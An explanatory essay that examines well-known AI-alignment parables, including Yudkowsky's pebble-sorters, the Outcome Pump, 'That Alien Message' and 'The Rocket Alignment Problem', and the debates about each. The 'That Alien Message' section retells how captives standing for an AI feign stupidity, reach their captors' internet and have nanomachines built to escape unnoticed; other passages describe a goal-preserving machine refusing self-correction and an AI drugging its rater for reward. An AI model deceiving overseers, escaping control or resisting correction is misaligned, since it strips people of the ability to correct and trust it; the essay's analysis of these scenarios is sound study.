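# Parables and fiction as a way of explaining AI alignment problems

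## Deciding what a story is to show: the pebble-sorters

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. It is hard to state that intention fully, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. It is also hard to get the system to act on it, because developers mostly train systems on examples and rewards rather than writing in the goals by hand. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, because people may be unable to correct it once it starts pursuing the wrong thing.

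When writers began to take up the alignment problem in the 2000s, they had no superintelligence to study, and existing programs could barely hold a conversation. Some writers turned to parables, short invented stories or dialogues that make a point about AI or about minds in general. The most prolific is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and did much of his early work in blog posts. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he explained to the science journalist John Horgan why he likes stories. He said that diagrams are enough to explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, but that to make someone feel what it is like to reason that way, he has to write a character who does it.

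Four alignment parables are especially well known:

- "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which a species that lives to sort pebbles debates whether a clever machine would sort them properly.
- "That Alien Message" (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which a humanity of geniuses decodes a signal from much slower beings.
- "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (Yudkowsky, 2018), a dialogue about aiming a rocket at the Moon in a world that lacks the physics for it.
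- "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, in which a company's forecasting machine begins to influence the events it forecasts.

### Intuition pumps, and what they are for

In 1980 the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for stories of this kind, thought experiments built to draw out a particular intuition. He thought good intuition pumps were among the best tools philosophers have, though some readers took the term for an insult. He advised treating a thought experiment as a machine with knobs and turning every knob, an approach he credited to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. This means changing one detail at a time and seeing whether the intuition survives. If it fades, it depended partly on that detail, which then needs a defence of its own.

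A writer can't decide what a story should show without first knowing what the intuition it produces is meant to support. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, distinguishes three uses of an analogy, and the distinction applies equally well to parables. A writer may use one to explain an unfamiliar concept, to evoke a picture in the reader's head, or as one case in a reference class, a set of comparable cases used to estimate how often something happens. An invented story can explain and evoke, but it can't serve as a case in a reference class because its events never happened and so have no frequency.

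Deciding what a story is to show matters because the same story can be used to support two different claims. A possibility claim is that something could happen, for example that a superintelligence could have goals no human would endorse. A plausibility claim is that it is likely to happen, for example that the superintelligence some company eventually builds will probably have such goals. One coherent example, even a fictional one, is enough for the possibility claim, but the plausibility claim needs evidence about how companies build their systems and what usually results.

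### The pebble-sorters

The creatures in Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) care only about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They eat, mate and trade only in order to sort. They cannot explain what makes a heap correct. They agree about small heaps, such as those of 23 or 29, but disagree about larger ones. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and educated opinion took centuries to turn against him. Later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, which persuaded both sides to stop building heaps of 1957.

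Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime", but the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, a number divisible only by 1 and itself. Biko's heap fails because 91 = 7 × 13. The philosopher's exhibit works because 19 × 103 = 1957. The Pebblesorter who exclaims "13!" to settle an argument about 91 has given a proof, although nobody on the planet could explain why it is one.

Then the Pebblesorters get computers and start planning to build an AI that can improve itself. A school of sceptics, the Heap Relativists, warns that such a machine might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Almost everyone else finds this ridiculous. They argue that a mind the size of a planet would see at once that 8 is wrong, and that a mind too stupid to see it would be too stupid to be dangerous. They also point out that richer and better educated civilizations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors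 fought over, and that their nearest animal relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3, and occasionally an incorrect 9. They conclude that a smarter mind will make better heaps and that they have no reason to worry, so they throw algorithms together at random on big computers and wait for intelligence to emerge.

The technical point comes in a passage where the Pebblesorters imagine that Biko had built an AI in his own day. The AI is an expected utility maximizer, which means it scores possible futures with a fixed utility function and takes whichever action has the highest score on average. Biko's function counts heaps of 91. The Pebblesorters say a clever enough machine would surely notice the mistake and rewrite its function to favour 101 or 103.

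Would it? Let U be the number of 91-pebble heaps in a given future. Rewriting itself is one of the actions open to the machine, so it scores that action as it scores any other, by the U it has now. If it rewrites itself, it will spend the future building heaps of 103, and U will be low. If it leaves itself alone, it will go on building heaps of 91, and U will be high. So it leaves itself alone. It may know perfectly well that 91 is 7 × 13, and that the Pebblesorters will one day scatter every heap it makes. Neither fact changes the count. (The reasoning assumes a machine that really does weigh every choice by one fixed function, which is an idealization. Today's trained systems need not work like that.)

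### The point as an argument

Set out in steps, the story comes to something like this:

1. Which heaps are correct is a matter of fact, and a clever enough mind could learn it.
2. Learning which heaps are correct does not by itself make a mind want to build them.
3. What a mind does depends on what it wants as well as on what it knows.
4. So a mind could be as clever as you like and still build heaps of 8.
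5. Human values are to a machine what correct heaps are to us: something it could learn all about without sharing.
6. So a superintelligence could understand human values and not act on them.

The step from pebbles to people is number 5, and Yudkowsky leaves it for the reader to supply.

An early commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* thought the story proved the opposite. The commenter argued that a superintelligent AI would easily work out that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, even if they had not noticed. So if they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make a heap of 8, 9 or 1957 pebbles. By the same reasoning, the commenter thought, people who build an AI able to talk with humans will give it something like human morality without trying.

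Another reader gave a good reply: you too can tell that 8 is incorrect, so are you now going to devote your life to prime-numbered heaps? Anyone who has followed the story understands the Pebblesorters' rule better than the Pebblesorters do, yet has no wish to act on it. This shows directly that knowing a rule is different from caring about it.

Still, the objection is partly right. If someone could program a machine to care about whatever the Pebblesorters mean by "correct", they would not need to know what that is, because the machine could work it out for itself. But the Pebblesorters don't do this, and the objector does not explain how they would. Another commenter illustrated the difficulty with a debate over whether to switch the machine on. An elder says that it must sort correctly because correctness is obvious. An outsider who knows about primes can give a better reason, which is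 that any mind powerful enough to matter would have to be good at finding patterns and could hardly miss this one. The outsider therefore has grounds for some confidence, at least about what the machine will know. The elder has no such grounds, and we are in the same position as the elder when it comes to human morality.

### What the story supports

Four years after the story appeared, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to its central idea, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is only the claim that for any goal an agent could pursue, however pointless, there is some possible agent that pursues it. The strong form is the further claim that this agent need not be any more contorted or inefficient than the goal requires.

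The weak form is a possibility claim, so one coherent example is enough to support it, and the pebble-sorter story provides one in Biko's machine. The story does little to support the strong form, since nobody in it gets as far as designing a working machine. It offers no evidence about which goals training will produce.

Varying the story's details, which Dennett calls turning the knobs, shows that some of them don't matter to the argument. It would still work if even numbers or perfect squares replaced the primes, or if the Pebblesorters were robots (Yudkowsky says at the outset that they might be synthetic). One reader complained that a species with computers ought to have discovered prime numbers. That is true, but the argument needs only an indifferent machine, so the Pebblesorters don't have to be ignorant.

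The intuition that the machine's heaps could be anything at all is much weaker if the Pebblesorters train it instead of throwing algorithms together at random. They could train it on the records of every heap they have built and every argument they have had about heaps, and reward it whenever they approve of what it makes. The machine might then come to care about primes, or it might come to care about approval. Its behavior would look the same in both cases for small heaps, but would differ at 1957, where the Pebblesorters themselves were split. Which of these happens is an empirical question about training, and the original story doesn't help answer it.

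The choice of pebbles also matters. Readers find it easy to believe that a brilliant mind could be indifferent to primes because they are indifferent themselves. If the story were about suffering instead, some readers would object. A moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants, may hold that a fully rational mind would see that suffering is bad and so would try to prevent it. Derek Parfit's best-known example here is a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He has no false beliefs and is perfectly consistent, yet he seems irrational, which suggests that rationality involves more than pursuing one's goals efficiently.

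The orthodox reply might be that I can ignore the Pebblesorters without being wrong about arithmetic, and that Parfit's man need not be wrong about anything either.

Perhaps Parfit's man ought to care about Tuesdays, but his intelligence has not made him care, and the example gives no reason to think that more intelligence would. A realist who wants to deny the orthogonality thesis therefore has to show that intelligence brings the kind of rationality that Parfit's man lacks. The pebble story cannot settle whether it does, because Yudkowsky chose a value that nobody outside the story holds.

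He does have an answer to the Pebblesorters' appeal to history. Every civilization in their record already wanted correct heaps, so each built better ones as it learned more. No clever mind in the record wanted something else, and the AI might be the first that does.

### When the point stays implicit

Even sympathetic readers drew different morals from the pebble-sorters. Among the comments on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, one reader takes the lesson to be that AI builders endanger themselves by believing in objective morality. Another thinks the Heap Relativists are right. A third decides that the Pebblesorters should have worked out their rule and programmed it in, and admits to missing this at first. These differences did little harm, but a parable Yudkowsky had published the year before caused a much longer quarrel.

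In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until an acceptable outcome occurs. If an outcome x normally has probability p(x), and the device resets with probability r(x) when x occurs, the final probability of x is proportional to p(x) × (1 − r(x)). For example, if the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin ends up tails with 99% probability.

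In Yudkowsky's story, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you cannot reach her. You have a pump that can reset time, but it does not take instructions in English, so you scan her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Each patch blocks only one disaster, and you also care about her health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality, which he says has a finite description but not a short one.

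(The explosion itself depends on a knob. As one commenter pointed out, rescues from burning buildings are far more common than explosions that hurl people out of them. If a rescue is ordinarily a thousand times likelier, the pump will favour the explosion only if its settings make it over a thousand times readier to accept that outcome. With gentler settings your mother probably gets out alive, though the credit belongs to the fire brigade and not to your wording.)

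So Yudkowsky stated a moral but not how it applied to AI, and other people supplied the application. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling, says that an advanced AI is better imagined as an Outcome Pump than as a super-butler, and that a mind unlike ours "wouldn't know what not to do". This makes it a story about machines that fail to understand. A story with that moral looked refuted once language models could discuss burning buildings quite sensibly.

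Barnett's own criticism was narrower, and people often misread it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) concerns what MIRI's researchers called the value identification problem, that of producing an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is, roughly as an ordinary person would. They had said this would be hard, but Barnett expressly denies that they ever expected AI to be incapable of understanding human values. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could read a description of an outcome and give a reasonable verdict in plain text. This takes more than understanding, since a system that understood human values might still lie or keep quiet. Barnett concludes that MIRI's researchers should think alignment somewhat easier than they used to, while granting that GPT-4 might not care about human values at all.

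In May 2024 Yudkowsky put a note at the top of the old essay. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as evidence that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He said the example was about how much information human values contain, not about an AI. This matters to a larger argument because it bears on what one would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

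Barnett replied to the note, although it does not name him. Yudkowsky then said that even a perfect device for scoring outcomes would not solve the main difficulty, since nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal. If the device is a person who presses a button, for example, the AI may learn to value the button press and drug the person to get it. Barnett thought that people could keep control of the scoring, because judging a result is usually easier than producing one. He also said that he had never called the parable false, since it hardly had a clear enough thesis to be false.

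Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the essay's text concerns what an AI could understand, since the pump has no mind. This also makes the story easy to misread, because a device that neither understands nor cares cannot show which of the two failings a reader should worry about. The pebble story separates them, with a machine that could recognize the primes at a glance and still build heaps of 8. Yudkowsky's claim that the essay has nothing to do with AI is also hard to accept, given that he writes in it about genies of increasing intelligence. One later reviewer of Barnett's post called the denial implausible, and another reader preferred to go on enjoying the essay as a parable about AI, despite what Yudkowsky now said.

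Much of the disagreement depends on which claim readers take the exploding building to illustrate. If the claim is that nobody can write down what they want in a short formula, it is still true, but it matters less now that models can learn this from examples. If the claim is that a machine will not understand what we want, language models are a counterexample. If the claim is that a machine that understands what we want may not want it too, GPT-4's good answers to ethical questions don't settle it, and the pebble-sorters are a better illustration.

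## Checking the premises a story rests on: "That Alien Message"

The pebble story needs only one coherent example to make its point, and readers don't have to believe anything about real pebbles. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, published the same year, depends on claims about information, physics and computer security that a reader can check. Some of these claims are essential to the conclusion, while others only fill in the setting.

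### The story and its numbers

In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every 1,005 milliseconds. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and the changes are synchronized only as seen from Earth. People start to read the changes as binary digits.

The bits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of 8. After 16,384 bits, or between four and five hours, the sequence begins to repeat approximately, which suggests a picture 512 cells wide in which each row looks much like the last. After 256 rows the stars stop. The message is 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and has taken about seven weeks to arrive.

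Scientists then spend ten years studying this one grid, and two theories survive. In one, the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. In the other, it is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision of the physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as predicted.

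Millennia later, people realise they are watching tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word "rock". The creatures are not very bright, and our universe is a simulation on one of their computers. Humanity works out their psychology, pretends to be stupid, and talks its way onto their internet. It then pays an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that came in the mail, and the contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. All this takes three of the aliens' days, or half a billion of our years, from the time they first speak to us. The humans stand for an AI, and the aliens for the people who built it.

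The story's numbers are consistent. Half a billion years, or about 183 billion days, pass for the humans in three alien days, so the humans are about 60 billion times faster. The ten years between grids therefore last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, who are filming at about 190 frames a second.

Yudkowsky makes three claims with this story, and they don't stand or fall together:

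- People use far less of the information in their sensory data than they could.
- A superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, under consideration by the third frame of a falling apple.
- A captive much faster and cleverer than its captors could get out before they noticed.

### How much a bit can tell you

Yudkowsky says he sometimes meets people who object that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, and says the limit is that one more bit cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

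To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a share p of the total probability predict that the next star will brighten, and that the rest predict it will dim. With probability p the star brightens, which eliminates a share 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it dims, which eliminates a share p. The expected share eliminated is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which has its maximum of ½ at p = ½. A surprising bit can eliminate more than half. If p is 0.99 and the star dims, 99% of the probability is eliminated, but this happens only one time in a hundred, and the average is just under 2%.

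This is a generous limit. If every bit of the first grid halved the number of remaining hypotheses, the grid could pick out one hypothesis from 2^4,194,304 equally likely ones, a number with more than a million digits.

For a picture of a mind that reached the limit, Yudkowsky turns to Solomonoff induction, an ideal of learning named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Take every computer program that could be producing the data, and give each a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so that each extra bit of length halves the weight. Then run them all, discard those whose output disagrees with the data, and let the rest vote on what comes next. No real computer can do this, since there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. (Yudkowsky adds that it would also simulate every computable sentient being, and he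 is glad that it is only a formalism.)

People fall far short of the limit, but so does everything else. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close. His argument counters the assumption that the limit must be low because it exists. He points out that a supernova's power output is also limited, yet a flame-retardant suit won't protect you from it. But we can't infer from a high limit how close a machine with finite computing power would get to it.

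In 2022, readers of LessWrong, the forum that hosts the story, tried a small version of the problem. The post *Contest: An Alien Message* granted that the aliens' message might be easy for Solomonoff induction, and asked whether minds with limited computing power could also figure it out. It supplied a binary file and gave readers about two weeks to work together to find a short program that would generate the file.

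Solvers noticed a pattern that recurred every 8 bytes and tried reading each block as a 64-bit floating-point number, a standard way for computers to store decimals. This gave 2,095 numbers, beginning 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05. Some were half of an earlier number, and some came in pairs, x followed by −x. The list starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5, and a rule extends it by working along from the beginning, taking two neighbours, a and b, at each step. If either is bigger than 2, ignoring its sign, the rule adds a/2 to the end of the list and moves along one place. Otherwise it adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a, and moves along two places. The solver's program was under twenty lines long and reproduced the file exactly.

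This modestly supports the claim about data, since a few people with ordinary computers extracted everything there was to know from about 17 kilobytes. But they shared a number format with the sender, while the humans in the story have to work out an unfamiliar code for whole numbers between −64 and 191 before they can do any physics. One participant, who had earlier argued that a strange file is hard to decode because its format is ambiguous, was disappointed that the encoding was so trivial. The contest file also contained no noise, and its data did not come from a physical world.

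Another LessWrong user then set a harder puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. The program behind it was about as long as the first one but took nearly ten minutes to run, and its author expected no one to find it. Solomonoff induction would give the two programs similar starting weights, because it weights programs by length regardless of running time. A mind with limited computing power has to take running time into account, and might never find the second program.

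### Three frames of a falling apple

Halfway through the story, Yudkowsky stops to give his moral. He writes that by the third frame of a falling apple, general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps less favored than Newton's theory. The first frame might suggest it if it showed a bent blade of grass.

The third frame matters because measuring acceleration takes three positions, while two give only a speed. At thirty frames a second, a falling apple drops about a centimetre further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, a difference a decent webcam would show.

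A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long analysis of this passage in 2023. Titotal agrees with Yudkowsky that the mathematics would be easy for a superintelligence, that a single image rules out a vast number of possible worlds, and that two images of an apple that has turned slightly could reveal that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. After that, the returns diminish quickly. Once a mind is fairly sure that the apple falls with constant acceleration, it can predict frame 21 from the first 20. In the formula above, p is then close to 1, so the expected loss 2p(1 − p) is close to 0. More pixels don't necessarily help either, as titotal illustrates with a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on.

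Nor do falling apples look much like evidence for Newton. His theory says that masses attract each other, but if you film two apples falling side by side, they both go straight down and show no sign of moving together. They do attract each other, but very weakly. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

and dividing by the mass gives each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². In ten seconds, with no other forces acting, each would move a little over a nanometre, or about a dozen hydrogen atoms side by side. Between the first frame and the third it would move less than a thousandth of the width of one atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard.

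(Some of the figures in the analysis are off. It gives the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s², apparently because titotal forgot to divide by the mass, and so has the apples taking five days to meet in empty space. They would need about 30 hours. None of this rescues the webcam.)

The webcam footage shows that things accelerate downwards, but many theories predict that. The ground might exert a constant force on everything. Objects might have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground, or they might just accelerate naturally until something stops them. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the machine has to suppose that something offscreen is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything it can see. Even then, the footage offers no evidence that gravity varies with distance at all, because the pull grows by only about three parts in ten million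 over a metre of fall. The machine therefore has no reason to prefer an inverse-square law, though one could argue that such a law is the natural one in three dimensions.

Another rival explanation is that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Einstein started from the same ambiguity, since someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. But he already knew a great deal of physics and was looking for a theory of gravity that would fit with it.

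Physicists separated such theories by isolating one variable at a time. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the pull between lead balls, the larger ones weighing about 160 kg each, with a delicate balance shielded from draughts. Gathering evidence for general relativity took still more care. Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38, the first estimate, from 1859). The Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers confirmed by photographing stars during an eclipse. Watching an apple fall indoors doesn't provide comparable evidence.

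Near the start of the analysis, titotal also tricks readers by showing them pictures of an apple and some grass and asking how a superintelligence might derive relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

### What counts as considering a hypothesis

Defenders of the passage replied that the laws of physics are short. One commenter guessed that general relativity takes less than a kilobyte to state, while an image can hold a couple of megabytes, which seems more than enough to identify it. Another answered that the machine also needs to specify that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and where they all are, before it can predict a single pixel, and that this would take up most of the description. The first commenter thought a megabyte might cover this.

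The comparison is flawed because it counts all the bits in the image, not just those that favour one theory over another. Suppose stating general relativity takes 500 more bits than stating that things fall with constant acceleration. Under Solomonoff induction, relativity then starts with 2^(−500) times the weight of the simpler theory. If both theories predict the three frames equally well, seeing the frames leaves that ratio unchanged.

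A physics-minded commenter doubted that relativity is more complicated than Newton's theory. They argued that we find Newton's simpler partly because we learn flat geometry first, and that a mind that had spent lifetimes on curved spaces might find Einstein's equation just as natural. titotal conceded that relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but not for a machine with only three frames. The commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim, which didn't seem to matter to anything they cared about.

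Much of this dispute is about the word "consideration". On titotal's reading, the machine gives relativity a decently high probability based on what it has seen. On a weaker reading, relativity is just one of a vast number of ideas the machine keeps in mind. People can keep only three or four theories in mind at a time, but a superintelligence might keep billions.

The weaker reading may well be true, but then the apple barely matters. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry before Einstein had a use for it. A machine that explores mathematics on its own could have thought of general relativity before anyone switched on the webcam. The sentence is memorable because it sounds like the stronger claim, which is wrong. Arthur Frost's script for a 2024 animated version of the story, which Yudkowsky reviewed, leaves the apple out, and the plot works just as well without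 it.

### Rediscovering relativity from old books

Einstein had much more information than three frames. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The journalist Zhang Jiaxin describes several similar attempts in *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on a report in *Nature*.

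According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to forget what it knows doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, so researchers train new models on old texts. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published before 1930. Its developers didn't use modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into the text. Leaks are still hard to prevent, and Nick Levine and colleagues found that a model with a 1930 cut-off could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

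Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the lift thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. At one point the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and Zhang reports that it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics without capturing how the phenomena were related.

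These failures are weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, since he was writing about a superintelligence and these models are small by current standards. A success wouldn't show that he was right about the apple either, because the model would have had the results of a great many experiments to draw on. The tests bear on a weaker claim, that a good enough mind could find a new theory in evidence people already have.

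A study led by Keyon Vafa, with Sendhil Mullainathan as senior author, is closer to the story's apple example. The researchers gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. The model learned something from them, but according to Zhang, it came up with a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question was whether AI has so far progressed from making good predictions to forming world models, not whether it ever could. The result is a real example of the problem of rival explanations, even though the model had far more data than three frames.

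Some physicists and AI researchers think something more basic is missing. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, observe that AI's best-known recent contributions to physics are predictors, which can be very accurate without offering much theory. They think AI lacks the skill to ask the right questions and invent the right principles. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind goes further in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), arguing that general relativity cannot have come from compressing observations, because Einstein had too few of them, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap he made.

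This partly helps Yudkowsky, because if Einstein needed so little data, then a shortage of data was not what held everyone else back. It is also partly awkward for him, because Solomonoff induction takes the idea of discovery as compression to its limit. But "structurally incapable" already looks too strong. Four months after Zahavy's paper, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance, although the AI had built it from ideas already in the literature.

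### Getting out unnoticed

The escape doesn't depend on deducing our physics from a webcam image of an apple, because a real AI would learn physics from the textbooks its makers train it on. It may depend on the difference in thinking speed, though, and a reader can test this by changing the story's details.

In the story, the humans need thirty alien minutes to learn the aliens' psychology and get internet access, and five more to work out the network. At 60 billion to one, that gives them about 3.5 million years and more than half a million years of human time. At only 10,000 to one, they would have seven months and five weeks, and the full three days would give them 82 years. The plan as written doesn't fit in 82 years, because solving the aliens' version of protein folding takes "a century or so" by itself, though a planet of Einsteins could still do a lot in that time.

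The captives don't have to finish in three days, however. If they took three alien months at 10,000 to one, they would have nearly 2,500 years. The animated version slows them down to about 3 billion to one, and the ending is the same. The exact speed is therefore not an essential premise, but the captors' inattention is, and it has to last longer if the captives are slower.

When the animation came out, the physicist who had criticized the apple example called it a fun story and a really bad analogy for AI risk. The humans in the story have a whole universe to compute with and can run real experiments for as long as they like, while an AI has whatever chips its owners give it. Until an AI has taken over part of the world, humanity will usually have more computing power, so it is misleading to imagine the AI having thousands of years to think and experiment.

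One could answer that the humans also have only what they are given, since their universe runs on the aliens' computer. But then the aliens are remarkably careless, because they have given a universe of computation to beings who, as far as they know, are still struggling to understand "rock". A company that runs an AI gets a bill for the computing and can at least see how much the AI is using.

The same critic pointed out that nobody could watch a five-dimensional creature touch a rock and work out how it reproduces, as the story's evolutionary psychologists try to do. That is a fair complaint about the story, but it doesn't make a real AI any safer. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people, so an AI would start out knowing far more about its captors than the humans in the story know about theirs.

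Another objection is that the aliens have never dealt with anything like us before. A real superintelligence would come after many weaker systems, some of which would probably have caused trouble already. The critic imagined a different opening message, in which the aliens say that the last people they contacted abused their internet and got a lot of people killed, so they are now watching our every move and will delete our universe if we try anything.

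One commenter replied that such differences are worth discussing but don't make the analogy a bad one, since nobody should make decisions by analogy anyway. Another agreed that the story was a poor analogy for AI risk, but thought it a fairly reasonable intuition pump for why a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be an existential danger unless people had taken other serious countermeasures. The aliens in the story take no such countermeasures, so a writer would have to give them a competent guard and see whether the plot still worked to find out how much the captives' intelligence would help against more careful captors.

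## Translating a story back into the technical problem: the Moon rocket and the Predict-O-Matic

Readers of "That Alien Message" soon see that the humans stand for an AI. Other parables are harder to decode. Readers can decode them by writing out a mapping, which lists what each element of the story stands for in the real problem. A mapping also exposes disanalogies, the differences between the story and the real case that affect the conclusion.

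### Beth's cannonballs

"The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue by Yudkowsky that MIRI published in 2018, tries to explain why MIRI's researchers had spent years on mathematics that seemed to have little to do with any AI people were building. It is set in a world with aircraft and cannons but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso, who believes that the Sun circles the Earth, has heard that Beth's employer, the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, is worried about "spaceplanes". He asks whether the danger is high winds or people with bad intentions. Beth says the problem is instead that a rocket aimed at the Moon won't get there, and nobody knows where else to point it.

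Alfonso suggests aiming ahead of the Moon and steering on the way. When Beth asks for a sketch of the route, he says it goes from the Earth to the Moon. Her institute is studying how to fire an ideal cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, so that it circles forever. Alfonso protests that nobody will reach the Moon in a cannonball, and Beth agrees. But she argues that anyone who could plot a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, and since nobody can solve that problem, nobody is close to plotting a landing.

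We have the physics that Beth lacks, so we can check that the problem is easy. The ball circles the Earth when gravity supplies the acceleration that its curved path requires, v²/R = g. With R = 6,370 km and g = 9.8 m/s², v is about 7.9 km/s, and the ball completes an orbit in 84 minutes. We can't check in the same way whether MIRI's own problems relate to alignment as the cannonball problem relates to the Moon landing.

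The main elements translate like this:

| In the dialogue | In alignment research |
|---|---|
| Aiming a rocket at the Moon | Specifying a goal in such a way that a powerful AI really pursues it |
| "Tiling positions": firing a cannonball so that it keeps returning to its starting point | Tiling agents: how an AI could build a cleverer successor and have good reason to trust it, and its successors in turn, to keep the same goal |
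| "Logical undiscreteness": getting from a changing acceleration to a position, which takes calculus | Logical uncertainty: how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that you have not had time to prove or disprove |
| An ideal cannonball on an airless, perfectly round Earth | Simplified agents, such as ones with unlimited computing power |
| Steering fins that may stop working high up | Methods of correcting an AI that work on weak systems but may fail on a superintelligence |

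### How the dialogue fared

A LessWrong reviewer who tried this exercise in 2020 found the likeness elegant but said that working out the mapping took more effort than reading a direct explanation. The reviewer spent about five minutes on what cannonballs have to do with tiling agents before deciding that "tiling" was mostly a pun. The problem with tiling agents is how an AI that builds its own successors can keep its goal the same, whereas in the rocket story the ball doesn't need to return to where it started, and understanding almost any trajectory would be progress.

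The reviewer also pointed out that a rocket has controls, so once you understand trajectories, you know how to use the engine to reach the Moon. But MIRI could solve its version of the cannonball problem, by working out how an ideal agent reasons, and still not know how to give that agent a good goal.

Another complaint was that the dialogue leaves out why failure would be irreversible. Alfonso could have said that if conditions are different high up, engineers will find out when they start launching things, which is a sensible plan for rockets. For AI, MIRI answers that a superintelligence with the wrong goal may leave nobody able to try again, but Beth can't say this about a rocket that misses the Moon. One commenter tried to repair the story by having her warn that the first rocket to miss would destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. Others thought this strained the analogy. One of them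 replied that the dialogue only illustrates a kind of research, and that the arguments for getting AI right the first time are elsewhere. This is a fair defence, but it means the dialogue doesn't explain why anyone should do the research now.

One reader said the story was the first thing that made clear that MIRI studied tiling agents because they exposed a confusion, not because it expected future systems to fail in that way. Another was less convinced by MIRI's research after reading it, partly because real AI researchers seemed more competent than Alfonso's engineers. This reader also could not see why the analogy should count as evidence that MIRI was right. It should not count as evidence, because by Barnett's distinction an invented story can only explain or evoke.

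An essay published in 2015 was an attempt to rewrite an early draft of the dialogue in plain prose. A participant in the 2018 discussion who knew this history thought the essay communicated the idea less well than the dialogue, and that the dialogue worked best for people who already knew what MIRI was. Several readers had missed that nobody in the story has invented calculus, and Beth's vagueness is merely annoying to a reader who doesn't realize this.

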